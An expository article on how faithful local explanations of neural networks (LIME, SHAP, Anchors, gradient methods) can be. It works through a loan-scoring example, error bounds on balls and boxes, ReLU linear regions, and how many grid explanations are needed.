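# How Accurate Local Explanations of Neural Networks Can Be: Bounds, Proofs and Validation

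## What a local explanation claims and how its fidelity is measured

A local explanation of a neural network is a simple description of how the network behaves near one particular input. The network is a mathematical function whose parameters, often millions of them, a computer has adjusted to fit example data, and nobody can tell from that many numbers why a given input led to a given output. Engineers therefore approximate the network near that input with something simpler, such as a weighted sum of a few features or an if-then rule. This approximation is called the surrogate, and its fidelity is how closely it matches the network. The common methods belong to the field of explainable artificial intelligence and mostly date from 2009 onwards.

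*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes a judgment that suggests what people want from such explanations. In the case, which came from Austria, a mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment had rated the customer's credit as insufficient. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the assessor had used the data, and that it could be appropriate to state how far a change in the data would have changed the result. Such a statement concerns inputs other than the customer's own, so it can be wrong even when the account of the actual decision is right.

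### One refused loan

Take an invented network that scores loan applications and approves those that reach 0.5. An applicant earns 40,000 euros a year, spends 45% of it on debt, scores 0.42 and receives a refusal. The letter explains that each further 10,000 euros of income adds 0.10 to the score and each further 10 percentage points of debt subtract 0.06. Write $u$ for income above 40,000 in units of 10,000 euros, and $v$ for the debt ratio above 45% in units of 10 points. The letter then amounts to the formula

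$$g(u,v) = 0.42 + 0.10u - 0.06v.$$

Suppose that the network, near this applicant, actually follows

$$f(u,v) = 0.42 + 0.10u - 0.06v - 0.03u^2,$$

so that extra income helps less and less. An applicant who reads the letter and comes back with an income of 50,000 euros expects 0.52 and an approval. The network returns 0.49 and the refusal stands. Had the same person cut the debt ratio by 20 points instead, both formulas would have given 0.54. Half of the advice was good, and nothing in the letter indicates which half.

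### The pair (R, g)

The letter does not state where its formula applies. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) define a local explanation of $f$ at an input $x$ as a pair $(R, g)$, where $R$ is a region containing $x$ and $g$ is a function meant to approximate $f$ on $R$. Their definition is for classifiers with two outputs, but it also works for scores. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) contains an earlier version of the idea, in which a local explanation is a rule that predicts the network's response in a neighbourhood of a point.

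Any explanation can look good or bad depending on the choice of region $R$. If $R$ holds only the applicant, the constant 0.42 matches the network perfectly, but the applicant learns nothing beyond the score already received. If $R$ covers every possible application, a faithful $g$ would have to reproduce the whole network, and the lender might as well use $g$ instead. Useful explanations cover regions between these extremes. On the box of incomes from 30,000 to 50,000 euros and debt ratios from 35% to 55%, the letter's formula stays within 0.03 of the network's score. At 90,000 euros, if the curve continued that far, the formula would give 0.92 and the network 0.17.

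Anchors (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) fits the definition best of the popular methods. It searches for a rule under which the model almost always makes the same prediction. The region is the set of inputs that satisfy the rule, and the surrogate is a constant. For an ensemble of decision trees that modelled loans on the Lending Club website, one rule predicted "bad loan" for a FICO credit score of at most 649. In the invented case, predicting "refuse" for the whole box is wrong for about 9% of applicants spread evenly across it, too many for the 95% precision that Ribeiro and colleagues require. Capping income at 45,000 euros shrinks the box by a quarter and reduces the errors to about 2%.

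Gradient explanations report the slope of the output with respect to each feature at $x$. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) used the gradient of the predicted probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied the method to image classifiers and described it as a first-order Taylor expansion, the linear function that matches the network's output and slope at $x$. The loan letter is an explanation of this type. Such an explanation gives $g$ explicitly but leaves $R$ at best implicit. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg interpret $R$ as a small ball around $x$ whose radius varies with the method.

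Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME first describes the input $x$ by yes/no features, such as whether a word is present. It then generates variants of $x$, queries the model on each, weights each variant by $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from $x$, and fits a linear formula with a limited number of nonzero coefficients. The region that the explanation covers has no sharp edge, because the variants' weights shrink gradually with distance, at a rate set by the width $\sigma$. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that LIME coefficients vary with this width on a German dataset of 1,000 credit applicants. In the tabular version that Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed in *Explaining the Explainer*, the yes/no feature for income is whether a variant falls in the same quarter of the income distribution as the applicant, so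 its coefficient does not measure the effect of an extra euro.

SHAP is harder to interpret as a local approximation. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, also use a linear formula over yes/no features, where "no" means that the feature's value is unknown. The formula has to match the network at $x$, and its weights, the Shapley values of cooperative game theory, divide the gap between the applicant's score and the average score among the features. Weighted regression over all subsets of known features yields these values, but the regression weights have little to do with nearness to $x$. With four features, a subset that keeps one feature has weight 0.25, the same as a subset that keeps three, while a subset that keeps two has weight 0.125. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that it is unclear which region or local classifier a SHAP explanation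 corresponds to. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, fit the regression version of SHAP into a common scheme of local approximation, but the "neighbourhood" is made by switching features off.

The sign of a SHAP value doesn't reliably show an applicant whether raising a feature would raise the score. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Suppose the letter's formula is the entire model, and the average applicant earns 40,000 euros and has a debt ratio of 50%. Income then gets a value of 0, although a higher income would raise the score. Debt gets +0.03, although more debt would lower it. Someone who knew the averages could still work out the slopes of a linear model. But *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques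 and colleagues, 2022) proves that for rich model classes, including neural networks, SHAP and related methods can do no better than random guessing at whether raising a feature raises the output.

### Measuring the mismatch

Worst-case error is the largest gap anywhere in the region, $\max_{z \in R} |f(z) - g(z)|$. Average error is the mean of that gap over a stated distribution on the region. Many papers square the gap before averaging. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), for example, reports the root-mean-square error over 50,000 synthetic points drawn within a fixed radius.

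Because a classifier's users care about its decisions, local loss measures the share of the data in $R$ on which the surrogate and the network decide differently. The table gives all of these measures for the loan box, assuming that applicants are spread evenly over it. The three surrogates differ only in the constant term.

| Constant term of g | Error at the applicant | Worst-case error | Average error | Root-mean-square error | Local loss |
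|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 (the gradient formula) | 0 | 0.030 | 0.0100 | 0.0134 | 4.1% |
| 0.41 (least squares) | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.0077 | 0.0089 | 2.2% |
| 0.405 (smallest worst case) | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.0091 | 0.0102 | 2.1% |

Each row is best on at least one measure. Only the gradient formula reproduces the applicant's own score, but it is the worst of the three on every other measure.

A low average error can also hide errors where people use the explanation. The gradient formula disagrees with the network on only 4.1% of the box, but in every disagreement the formula approves an applicant whom the network rejects. As a result, the network rejects 31% of the applicants in the box whom the formula approves. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) study a related gap between two kinds of error. Fidelity error is the average squared mismatch. Relevance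 error, for a classifier, is the chance that the network decides differently on another input to which the explanation assigns the same score as $x$. For inputs made of yes/no features and linear explanations that match the network at $x$, they prove that relevance error is at most $(1+e^{-\sigma})^k$ times fidelity error, where $k$ is the maximum number of features used and $\sigma$ here sets how tightly the test inputs cluster around $x$. With five features and $\sigma = 3$, the factor is about 1.3. It rises to 32 when $\sigma = 0$, which means testing on all inputs equally, so a fidelity error of 0.02 then guarantees only that relevance error is at most 0.64.

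The test distribution must be chosen with the same care. The usual measure perturbs a real input and averages the difference between $f$ and $g$ at the perturbed points. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (Li, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2020) calls this neighbourhood fidelity. Random noise readily produces impossible applicants, such as a 25-year-old with 20 years of employment, and a surrogate can fit them well at the expense of accuracy on realistic ones. The paper proposes a mirrored version, which measures how well the explanations of nearby inputs predict the network's output at a real test point.

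The measures above apply to a single explanation. An explainer is the procedure that produces an explanation for every input. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg grade it by fixing a threshold $\gamma$ and reporting the share of inputs whose local loss is at least $\gamma$. They prefer this to averaging the loss because an average doesn't distinguish between different kinds of failure. For example, an explainer with a local loss of 1% everywhere has the same average as one with a loss of 50% for one applicant in fifty and zero for the rest. With $\gamma = 5\%$, the first scores 0 and the second 2%.

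Two further quantities describe the size of the regions, and a high or low value of either is not good or bad in itself. Local mass is the share of the whole data distribution that falls inside one explanation's region, so a box that contains 3% of all applicants has local mass 0.03. For an anchor, Ribeiro and colleagues call the corresponding quantity coverage, though they measure it under the perturbation distribution. Locality, written $\lambda$, is the smallest local mass among all of an explainer's explanations. If the smallest region contains two applicants in 10,000, then $\lambda = 0.0002$, and someone with 1,000 published decisions should expect 0.2 of them to fall in that region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's theorems on how hard outside auditing is rest on this scarcity of data.

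### Distance, slope and curvature

A region such as "within radius $r$ of $x$" depends on the norm, which is the way distance is measured. If income rises by one unit and the debt ratio falls by one, the distance is $\sqrt{1^2+1^2} \approx 1.41$ in the Euclidean norm and 1 in the largest-coordinate norm. If 100 features each move by one unit, the distances are 10 and 1, so the same radius can describe very different regions. The region also depends on the units. If income were measured in single euros, differences in debt ratio would have a negligible effect on distance.

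The Lipschitz constant $L$ bounds how fast the network's output can change, and is the smallest number for which $|f(y)-f(z)| \le L\,\|y-z\|$ for all $y$ and $z$ in the region. In the loan box, the network is steepest at the lowest income, where the slopes are 0.16 for income and −0.06 for debt. In the Euclidean norm this gives $L = \sqrt{0.16^2+0.06^2} \approx 0.17$. In the largest-coordinate norm it gives $0.16+0.06 = 0.22$, because a step of length 1 in that norm can change both features by a full unit.

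The curvature bound $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient can change: $\|\nabla f(y)-\nabla f(z)\| \le \beta\,\|y-z\|$. Between 40,000 and 50,000 euros the income slope drops from 0.10 to 0.04 while the debt slope stays the same, which makes $\beta = 0.06$. A linear network would have $\beta = 0$ however steep it was. Many real networks have no finite $\beta$, including those built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. These networks are made of linear pieces, and their gradient jumps wherever two pieces with different slopes meet, though their Lipschitz constant is still finite.

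### Existence, discovery and checking

Discussions of whether local explanations "work" tend to conflate three questions: how good the best possible surrogate is, whether the method finds it, and whether anyone can check the result. In the loan box, every linear formula has a worst-case error of at least 0.015. This minimum depends on the network, the region and the restriction to linear formulas, not on the algorithm used. When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, they acknowledged that a model that is highly non-linear even close to the input may have no faithful linear explanation.

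A method may miss a good surrogate even when one exists. Garreau and von Luxburg applied tabular LIME to a linear model, $f(x) = 10x_1 - 10x_2$, with eight further features that had no effect, so a perfect linear explanation was possible. With the width of the weighting set to 1, LIME returned coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1 for two features of equal importance. At a width of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation. More samples would not have helped, since these are the values LIME converges to as the sample grows. LIME minimises a weighted loss over binned features, and the result differs from the linear formula that matches the model. Computation can also be the obstacle, since Koriche and colleagues prove that minimising relevance error for a neural network is NP^PP-hard, well beyond what exact solvers can handle.

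Checking an explanation's fidelity requires access to the network. The lender can query the network on any invented application and compare the output with what the explanation predicts, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggested in the LIME paper that users should see such an estimate of faithfulness. The applicant has only one decision and one letter, so they can't tell how faithful the explanation is, even if it is excellent. Checking fidelity also doesn't establish whether the explanation narrows down what the network could be. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025) addresses that question.

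An explanation's fidelity depends on where and how it is measured. Han and colleagues prove that for any explanation that is accurate on one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least as large as the distance between the network and the whole surrogate class. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, make a similar case for attribution methods and propose a checklist of assumptions that authors should report. A fidelity claim should state at least the region, the surrogate class and the error measure, including the distribution if the measure is an average. The loan letter could have done this in one sentence: for incomes between 30,000 and 50,000 euros and debt ratios between 35% and 55%, this linear formula is within 0.03 of the network's score everywhere. An applicant to whom the formula gave a score of 0.52 would then have known that approval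 was not certain.

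## Bounding the error of one explanation in its region

The loan letter's margin of 0.03 came from knowing the network's exact formula near the applicant. Nobody has such a simple formula for a real network. But we can still bound a surrogate's error over a region without checking every point in it if we know how steep the network can be or how fast its slope can change.

### Upper bounds on a ball

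Let the region be a ball, meaning all inputs $z$ within Euclidean distance $r$ of $x$. The simplest surrogate is the constant $g(z) = f(x)$. By the definition of the Lipschitz constant $L$,

$$|f(z) - f(x)| \le L\,\|z-x\| \le Lr.$$

No other constant has a better guarantee. If $f$ is linear with slope $L$, its output ranges from $f(x) - Lr$ to $f(x) + Lr$, so every constant differs from one endpoint by at least $Lr$.

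The tangent surrogate, $g(z) = f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot(z-x)$, also uses the slope at $x$. This is the gradient explanation. Write $h = z - x$ and move from $x$ to $z$ in a straight line. The network's output changes according to the slopes along the way, while the tangent keeps the initial slope throughout, so its error is

$$f(x+h) - f(x) - \nabla f(x)\cdot h = \int_0^1 \big[\nabla f(x+th) - \nabla f(x)\big]\cdot h \, dt.$$

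A fraction $t$ of the way along the path, the gradient has changed by at most $\beta t\|h\|$, where $\beta$ is the curvature bound. The integrand is therefore at most $\beta t\|h\|^2$, so the integral is at most $\beta\|h\|^2/2$. Since $\|h\| \le r$, this is at most $\beta r^2/2$.

For the loan network, $\beta = 0.06$. On a ball of radius 1 (10,000 euros of income or 10 points of debt ratio), the tangent's error bound is 0.03, and the error reaches 0.03 at incomes of 30,000 and 50,000 euros. For the constant explanation 0.42, the error bound is 0.17 and the worst-case error is 0.14. Halving the radius halves the constant's bound but reduces the tangent's to a quarter, 0.0075. This faster decrease is the main argument for linear explanations in small regions.

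### What no linear surrogate can beat

Lowering the constant term of the loan formula halved its worst-case error to 0.015, so the tangent isn't always the best linear surrogate. To see how much a better choice can gain in general, take the bowl-shaped function $f(z) = \tfrac{\beta}{2}\|z\|^2$ around $x = 0$. Its gradient is $\beta z$, so its curvature bound is exactly $\beta$. Let $g$ be any linear surrogate, with or without a constant term, and let $e = f - g$ be its error. Pick two opposite points $p$ and $-p$ on the surface of the ball. Because $g$ is linear, $g(p) + g(-p) - 2g(0) = 0$, and therefore

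$$e(p) + e(-p) - 2e(0) = f(p) + f(-p) - 2f(0) = \beta r^2.$$

If the error never exceeds $E$ in absolute value, the left side is at most $4E$, so $E \ge \beta r^2/4$ for any choice of coefficients. The constant $g = \beta r^2/4$ attains this bound.

On the bowl, the tangent is at most a factor of two from optimal. With two or more features, it is optimal for some functions, such as the saddle $f(z) = \tfrac{\beta}{2}(z_1^2 - z_2^2)$, which has the same curvature bound but rises along one axis and falls along the other. For any linear $g$, the errors at the two ends of the first axis average $\beta r^2/2 - g(0)$, and those at the ends of the second axis average $-\beta r^2/2 - g(0)$. Whatever $g(0)$ is, at least one of these averages has absolute value $\beta r^2/2$ or more, so a better general guarantee than $\beta r^2/2$ would require more information about the network than $\beta$.

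### Boxes, dimension and the two kinds of error

A region is easier to read as a list of ranges, one per feature, than as a ball. If each of $d$ features may move by at most $s$ in either direction, the region is a cube of half-width $s$ whose corners lie at distance $s\sqrt{d}$ from the centre. The tangent bound becomes $\beta d s^2/2$. On the bowl, every linear surrogate has a worst-case error of at least $\beta d s^2/4$, by the three-point argument applied to two opposite corners. Both bounds grow with the number of features, even if $s$ stays the same.

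The average error grows more slowly. Draw points evenly from the cube and look for the linear surrogate with the smallest mean squared error on the bowl. By symmetry the bowl has no correlation with any feature, so the best slopes are all zero and the best surrogate is the bowl's mean value, $\beta d s^2/6$. The remaining error is the standard deviation of $f$. Each $z_i^2$ has mean $s^2/3$ and variance $s^4/5 - s^4/9 = 4s^4/45$. Adding up $d$ independent terms and multiplying by $\beta^2/4$ gives a variance of $\beta^2 d s^4/45$, and so a root-mean-square error of

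$$\beta s^2\sqrt{d/45}.$$

The table uses $\beta = 1$ and $s = 0.1$. The larger dimension, 784, is the number of pixels in a 28-by-28 image of a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset.

| Bowl on a cube, β = 1, s = 0.1 | d = 10 | d = 784 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case error of the tangent | 0.050 | 3.92 |
| Smallest worst-case error of any linear surrogate | 0.025 | 1.96 |
| Mean value of the function | 0.017 | 1.31 |
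| Smallest root-mean-square error of any linear surrogate | 0.0047 | 0.042 |
| Ratio of the smallest worst-case to the smallest root-mean-square error | 5.3 | 47 |
| R² of the least-squares surrogate | 0 | 0 |

The worst-case error occurs in the corners, where every feature is at its limit. At a random point, some features are near their limits and others near the centre, and with 784 of them the sum hardly varies. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent quantities, shows that the chance of the constant 1.31 being off by more than 0.5 at a random point is below two in 100 billion. In the corners it is off by 2.61. Random testing would not find those corners, but an adversary who can set every pixel could choose one directly.

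Minimizing the worst-case error also gives a different surrogate from minimizing the root-mean-square error. With 784 features, the constant with the smallest worst-case error is 1.96. Nearly all outputs lie close to 1.31, so this constant has a root-mean-square error of about 0.65, 16 times the minimum.

The last row of the table concerns R², a common measure of fit. It equals 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of $f$ over the same points, so a surrogate that does no better than the mean scores 0. On the bowl, the best linear surrogate is the mean, so R² is 0 for a cube of any size, even though the surrogate's typical error with 784 features is about 3% of the output. Adding a linear term with a slope of length 10 tilts the bowl without changing its curvature. The surrogate reproduces the added term exactly, so the error stays at 0.042, but the variance of $f$ rises from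 0.0017 to about 0.335 and R² rises to 0.995. Multiplying the tilted function by 100 leaves R² at 0.995 but raises the typical error to 4.2.

An applicant who wants to predict a new score needs a small absolute error. R² is more relevant for checking whether the listed slopes account for most of the variation nearby. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* replaces LIME's linear formula with a spline model and reports lower root-mean-square errors than LIME on every dataset tested. Those errors can't be compared with R² scores from other papers unless we know how much the network's output varied.

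### Measured fidelity and network depth

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, measured R² for LIME with three kinds of surrogate: the usual linear formula, a decision tree and a neural decision tree. To make the neural decision tree, they replaced an ordinary tree's hard yes/no splits with gradual ones, then adjusted these by gradient descent. For each test input, they perturbed the features at random and compared the surrogate's predictions with the network's on the perturbed samples. The network had four hidden layers of 512, 256, 128 and 64 neurons.

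| Dataset | Features | Linear | Decision tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| California Housing | 8 | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Wine | 13 | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Covertype | 54 | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
| Digits | 64 | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Ames Housing | 80 | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

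The linear surrogate's R² doesn't rise or fall steadily with the number of features. It is lowest with 64 features and second highest with 80. On Ames Housing, the linear surrogate fits better than both kinds of tree, so a more flexible surrogate doesn't always fit more closely.

In a second experiment, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos repeated the measurement on networks with increasing numbers of hidden layers. The linear surrogate's R² fell fastest. With three or more hidden layers it was often below 0.2 and sometimes close to zero, while the neural decision tree kept a high score. The direction is plausible, but the size of the effect is less certain. In the table above, the linear R² was never below 0.243 for a network with four hidden layers. The paper's text also mentions five datasets for the depth experiment, but the plot has eight panels. Because all the fidelity scores are R², a low value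 could mean either a large error or just that the network's output is nearly flat.

In the same paper, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos give a theoretical reason for the decline. They state that for a twice-differentiable $f$ with a nonzero Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) at $x$, every linear surrogate has a root-mean-square error of at least $c\,r^2$ times the size of the Hessian when $r$ is small. The bowl is an example. They label this proposition and two others, on the two kinds of tree, as informal, and call the bounds indicative. Their final ranking gives neural decision trees a much larger error than ordinary trees, but their stated rates imply the reverse. The proposition about linear surrogates also can't explain the behaviour of ReLU networks, whose second derivatives are zero almost everywhere.

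### ReLU networks: exact, but on small pieces

The gradient explanation of a ReLU network has no error until the input crosses into another linear piece. Beyond that, $\beta$ is infinite, so the bound $\beta r^2/2$ gives no information. However, the network's output and the tangent each change by at most $Lr$, so they differ by at most $2Lr$. The function $L|z|$ comes arbitrarily close to this bound when $x$ lies just to one side of zero. So when the ball reaches well past a nearby kink, the error shrinks only in proportion to $r$.

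Early theory about the size of the pieces concentrated on extreme cases. A network with $3n+4$ neurons can produce a sawtooth with $2^n$ teeth, so 34 neurons are enough for 1,024 teeth. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, pointed out that a little noise in the weights destroys most of the teeth, and studied randomly initialised networks instead. They proved that, on average, the number of pieces along a line grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, and the distance from a random input to the nearest boundary is at least a constant divided by the number of neurons.

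They then trained networks on MNIST for 20 epochs (passes through the data) and measured the distance at 10,000 points. It stayed between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of neurons. For 192 neurons that is 0.002 to 0.008. The nearest faces of the cube in the first table are 0.1 from its centre, so if the inputs are on comparable scales, an explanation for that cube would have to cover a great many pieces. In a flat square slice around three training images, Hanin and Rolnick counted on the order of 40,000 pieces for a network of this size.

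The average is a poor guide to any one input, because the distance varies by many orders of magnitude. But the distance for a given input is easy to calculate. For each neuron, one divides how far it is from switching on or off by the length of its gradient, and the smallest result is the distance. A lender with a ReLU network could print this distance on every letter as the radius within which the linear formula is exact.

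The ball usually covers only part of the piece, and the whole piece is harder to describe. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, prove that for almost all weights the average piece has at most $2d$ neighbours, whatever the network's width and depth. Every piece has at least as many neighbours as there are features or first-layer neurons, whichever is fewer. In an image network with 784 inputs and at least as many first-layer neurons, each piece therefore has at least 784 faces, and an exact statement of where the formula holds would need an inequality for every face. So even if the explanation's $g$ is readable, its largest exact $R$ is not. In Gaines and Bi's experiments, pieces that contain data tended to have more neighbours than the rest.

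Training moves the region boundaries. Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, counted how often neurons switch on or off along straight lines between held-out patients in the Breast Cancer Wisconsin data, which has 30 features. They used ten train/test splits and trained five networks per split, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Before training, neurons switched an average of 46 times along a line between two malignant cases and 71 times along a line between a malignant and a benign case. Training reduced the first count by 24% and raised the second by 19%. Along lines between random points unrelated to the data, the count fell by only 4%. The first count fell and the second rose in all 50 combinations of split and network, but these results come from a single dataset.

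This both helps and hurts a linear explanation. The network becomes simpler within a class, but it gains kinks along the path from one class to the other, and a refused applicant wants to know how to get from refusal to approval.

Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, measured how densely the boundaries between linear regions lie near the data, rather than along routes between points. They averaged this density over small random shifts in the neurons' thresholds. In a network trained on 1,000 MNIST images, it dropped in the final phase of training, in line with earlier observations by Humayun and colleagues. Hanin and Rolnick had seen little change, but over only 20 epochs. Patel and Montúfar also prove that a low density implies a small average slope over the data, up to constants that depend on the network, and where slopes are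 small even a constant surrogate is accurate.

The training objective also affects the number and size of the pieces. On a two-dimensional toy dataset, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) reports the most pieces for an ordinary supervised classifier and the largest average piece for a self-distillation model, which learns without labels. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) trains networks to have larger pieces, so that their gradients stay valid over longer distances.

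A linear explanation can still fit well when the pieces are small. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) points out that neighbouring pieces can carry nearly the same linear function, which makes their density a poor measure of nonlinearity. Suppose a ReLU network imitates the loan curve between 40,000 and 50,000 euros with 50 evenly spaced kinks, each lowering the income slope by 0.0012. The letter's formula is exact over a range of at most 200 euros, and at 50,000 euros it is off by about 0.03, as it was for the smooth network. If the kinks were a tenth as large, the pieces would be the same size but the error would be only 0.003. The error depends on how much the slope changes in total over the region and where those changes occur.

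### When the method misses a linear function

All of these bounds assume that someone has picked a sensible surrogate. The tangent passes the easiest test, because for a linear network $\beta = 0$ and its error is zero. The tabular version of LIME fails it. The unequal coefficients that Garreau and von Luxburg obtained for two equally important features follow from a formula that they derive for any linear $f$, assuming normally distributed samples. If a feature has slope $a_j$ and $x$ lies in a given quarter of its distribution, the coefficient for that quarter works out as

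$$a_j \times (\text{weighted mean of the feature inside the quarter} - \text{weighted mean outside it}),$$

where the weights favour variants near $x$. The coefficient is proportional to the true slope, but the factor in brackets depends on where the quarter lies and on the width of the weighting. When the two means coincide, as they did for the second feature at a width of 0.53, the coefficient is zero however steep the slope is.

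The surrogate's prediction at $x$ is also wrong in general. It equals the weighted average of $f$ over the variants that share all of $x$'s quarters, which is seldom $f(x)$. Suppose the loan score were exactly linear, the applicant's income quarter ran from 38,000 to 55,000 euros, and the weighted variants in it averaged 45,000, which is 5,000 more than the applicant's income. At 0.10 per 10,000 euros, income alone would make LIME's prediction for the applicant 0.05 too high. When Garreau and von Luxburg repeated the experiment 100 times, the errors at the explained input clustered around the value their theory predicts, not zero.

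No reweighting can repair this, because LIME's surrogate is constant in income within one quarter. The quarter spans 1.7 units, so the score changes by 0.17 across it and, by the bound for constants, any constant is off by at least 0.085 at one end. Han and colleagues object on similar grounds that a surrogate with yes/no inputs does not, strictly speaking, approximate a function of continuous inputs. As a minimum standard, they propose that if the network belongs to the surrogate class, an explanation method should return the network for some setting of its neighbourhood.

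### Outside the region

A good surrogate inside $R$ can still be a bad one elsewhere, and the no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues puts a number on how bad. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the class of surrogates, for example all linear formulas, let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of all possible inputs, and let $\ell(f,g,z)$ be the loss at $z$. The distance from the network to the class is the worst-case loss of the best single surrogate for all inputs:

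$$d(f,\mathcal{G}) = \min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\;\max_{z\in\mathcal{X}}\;\ell(f,g,z).$$

By the theorem, every explanation has some neighbourhood where its largest loss is at least this distance, $d(f,\mathcal{G})$. An explanation $g^*$ belongs to the class $\mathcal{G}$, so its largest loss over all inputs can't be smaller than that of the best member, which is $d(f,\mathcal{G})$. Some input therefore has a loss of at least $d(f,\mathcal{G})$, and the bound holds in any neighbourhood that contains this input. The bound is trivial only when the network is itself in the class, because $d(f,\mathcal{G})$ is then 0.

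Suppose the lender accepts applicants with incomes from 30,000 to 90,000 euros and the loan curve holds throughout that range. By the three-point argument, any linear formula in a letter to an applicant differs from the network by at least 0.135 for some income in the range. The formula in the example letter is wrong by 0.75 at 90,000 euros.

The theorem doesn't locate the failure, which could be nearby or far from anything the applicant would consider. The tangent bound limits how near it can be. With $\beta = 0.06$, the error $\beta r^2/2$ can't reach 0.135 until $r$ is about 2.1, which corresponds to an income of roughly 61,000 euros. An applicant who expects to earn more than that would be better served by a second letter with a different slope.

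## Counting how many explanations are enough: the grid construction

One explanation covers one region, so describing a network everywhere takes a collection of them. If every feature is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the possible inputs form the cube $[0,1]^d$, where $d$ is the number of features. The task is to cut this cube into regions and give each region a surrogate whose error never exceeds a chosen limit $\varepsilon$ within that region.

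### One constant per cell

Suppose the network's Lipschitz constant is $L$ in the largest-coordinate norm. In this norm, a ball of radius $s$ is a cube of half-width $s$, and such cubes fit together without gaps. By the bound for constants, the network's value at the centre of a cube is within $Ls$ of its value anywhere else in the cube. Choosing $s = \varepsilon/L$ keeps the error at or below $\varepsilon$. The cells are then $2\varepsilon/L$ wide, so $L/2\varepsilon$ of them, rounded up, cover each axis. The whole grid has

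$$\left\lceil \frac{L}{2\varepsilon} \right\rceil^d$$

cells. Each one is a complete local explanation: $R$ is a list of $d$ ranges and $g$ is a single number. Finding that number takes one query to the network, at the cell's centre. The construction needs no gradients and no fitting, only a valid $L$.

With $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the cells are 0.2 wide and there are five along each axis. The grid needs 25 explanations for two features, 9,765,625 for ten, and $5^{784}$, or about $10^{548}$, for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. A computer that made a billion queries per second would finish a grid for 20 features in a little over a day, but one for 30 features would take almost 30,000 years. Halving $\varepsilon$ or overestimating $L$ by a factor of two multiplies the count by $2^d$, which is 1,024 for ten features.

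The course chapter *Curses, Blessings, and Surprises in High Dimensions* credits the mathematician Richard Bellman with naming this growth the "curse of dimensionality". It occurs even when the cells aren't narrow in any one feature. In each cell of the MNIST grid, every pixel can vary over a fifth of its range, but the cell fills only one part in $10^{548}$ of the cube. If inputs were spread evenly over the cube, that fraction would also be the locality $\lambda$ of the explainer. For ten features and the same cell width, it would be about one in ten million.

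Fawzi (2019), in *Topics in Convex Optimisation*, uses the same kind of grid to find the minimum of a Lipschitz function from queries alone. That grid includes points on the faces of the cube, so its bound is $(\lfloor L/2\varepsilon \rfloor + 2)^d$, or $7^d$ in the example. Fawzi calls the method "not at all practical" for a large number of variables.

A refused applicant needs only the grid cell that contains their application, which the lender can compute on request. The count matters to someone who wants to know how the network behaves everywhere, such as a regulator who wants to read all the explanations in advance.

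Using fewer cells than the grid would require larger regions, where $L$ alone no longer guarantees the error. The covering number of a set is the smallest number of balls of a given radius that cover it. Sutherland (2025), in *Infinite H with Covering Numbers*, proves that in any norm, the covering number of a ball of radius $R$ by balls of radius $\eta \le R$ is between $(R/\eta)^d$ and $(3R/\eta)^d$. The lower limit holds because the small balls must together have at least the volume of the large one. In the largest-coordinate norm, the unit cube is a ball of radius 1/2, so with $\eta = \varepsilon/L$ the lower limit is $(L/2\varepsilon)^d$. The grid attains this limit exactly whenever $L/2\varepsilon$ is a whole number.

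### How the norm changes the count

Now let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm. A cell's corners are $s\sqrt{d}$ from its centre, so its half-width $s$ has to shrink to $\varepsilon/(L\sqrt{d})$. The count becomes

$$\left\lceil \frac{L\sqrt{d}}{2\varepsilon} \right\rceil^d.$$

The factor $\sqrt{d}$ is inside the power, so it greatly increases the number of grid cells. For $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it raises the count from 9.8 million to 1.1 trillion for ten features, and from $10^{548}$ to about $10^{1683}$ for 784 pixels.

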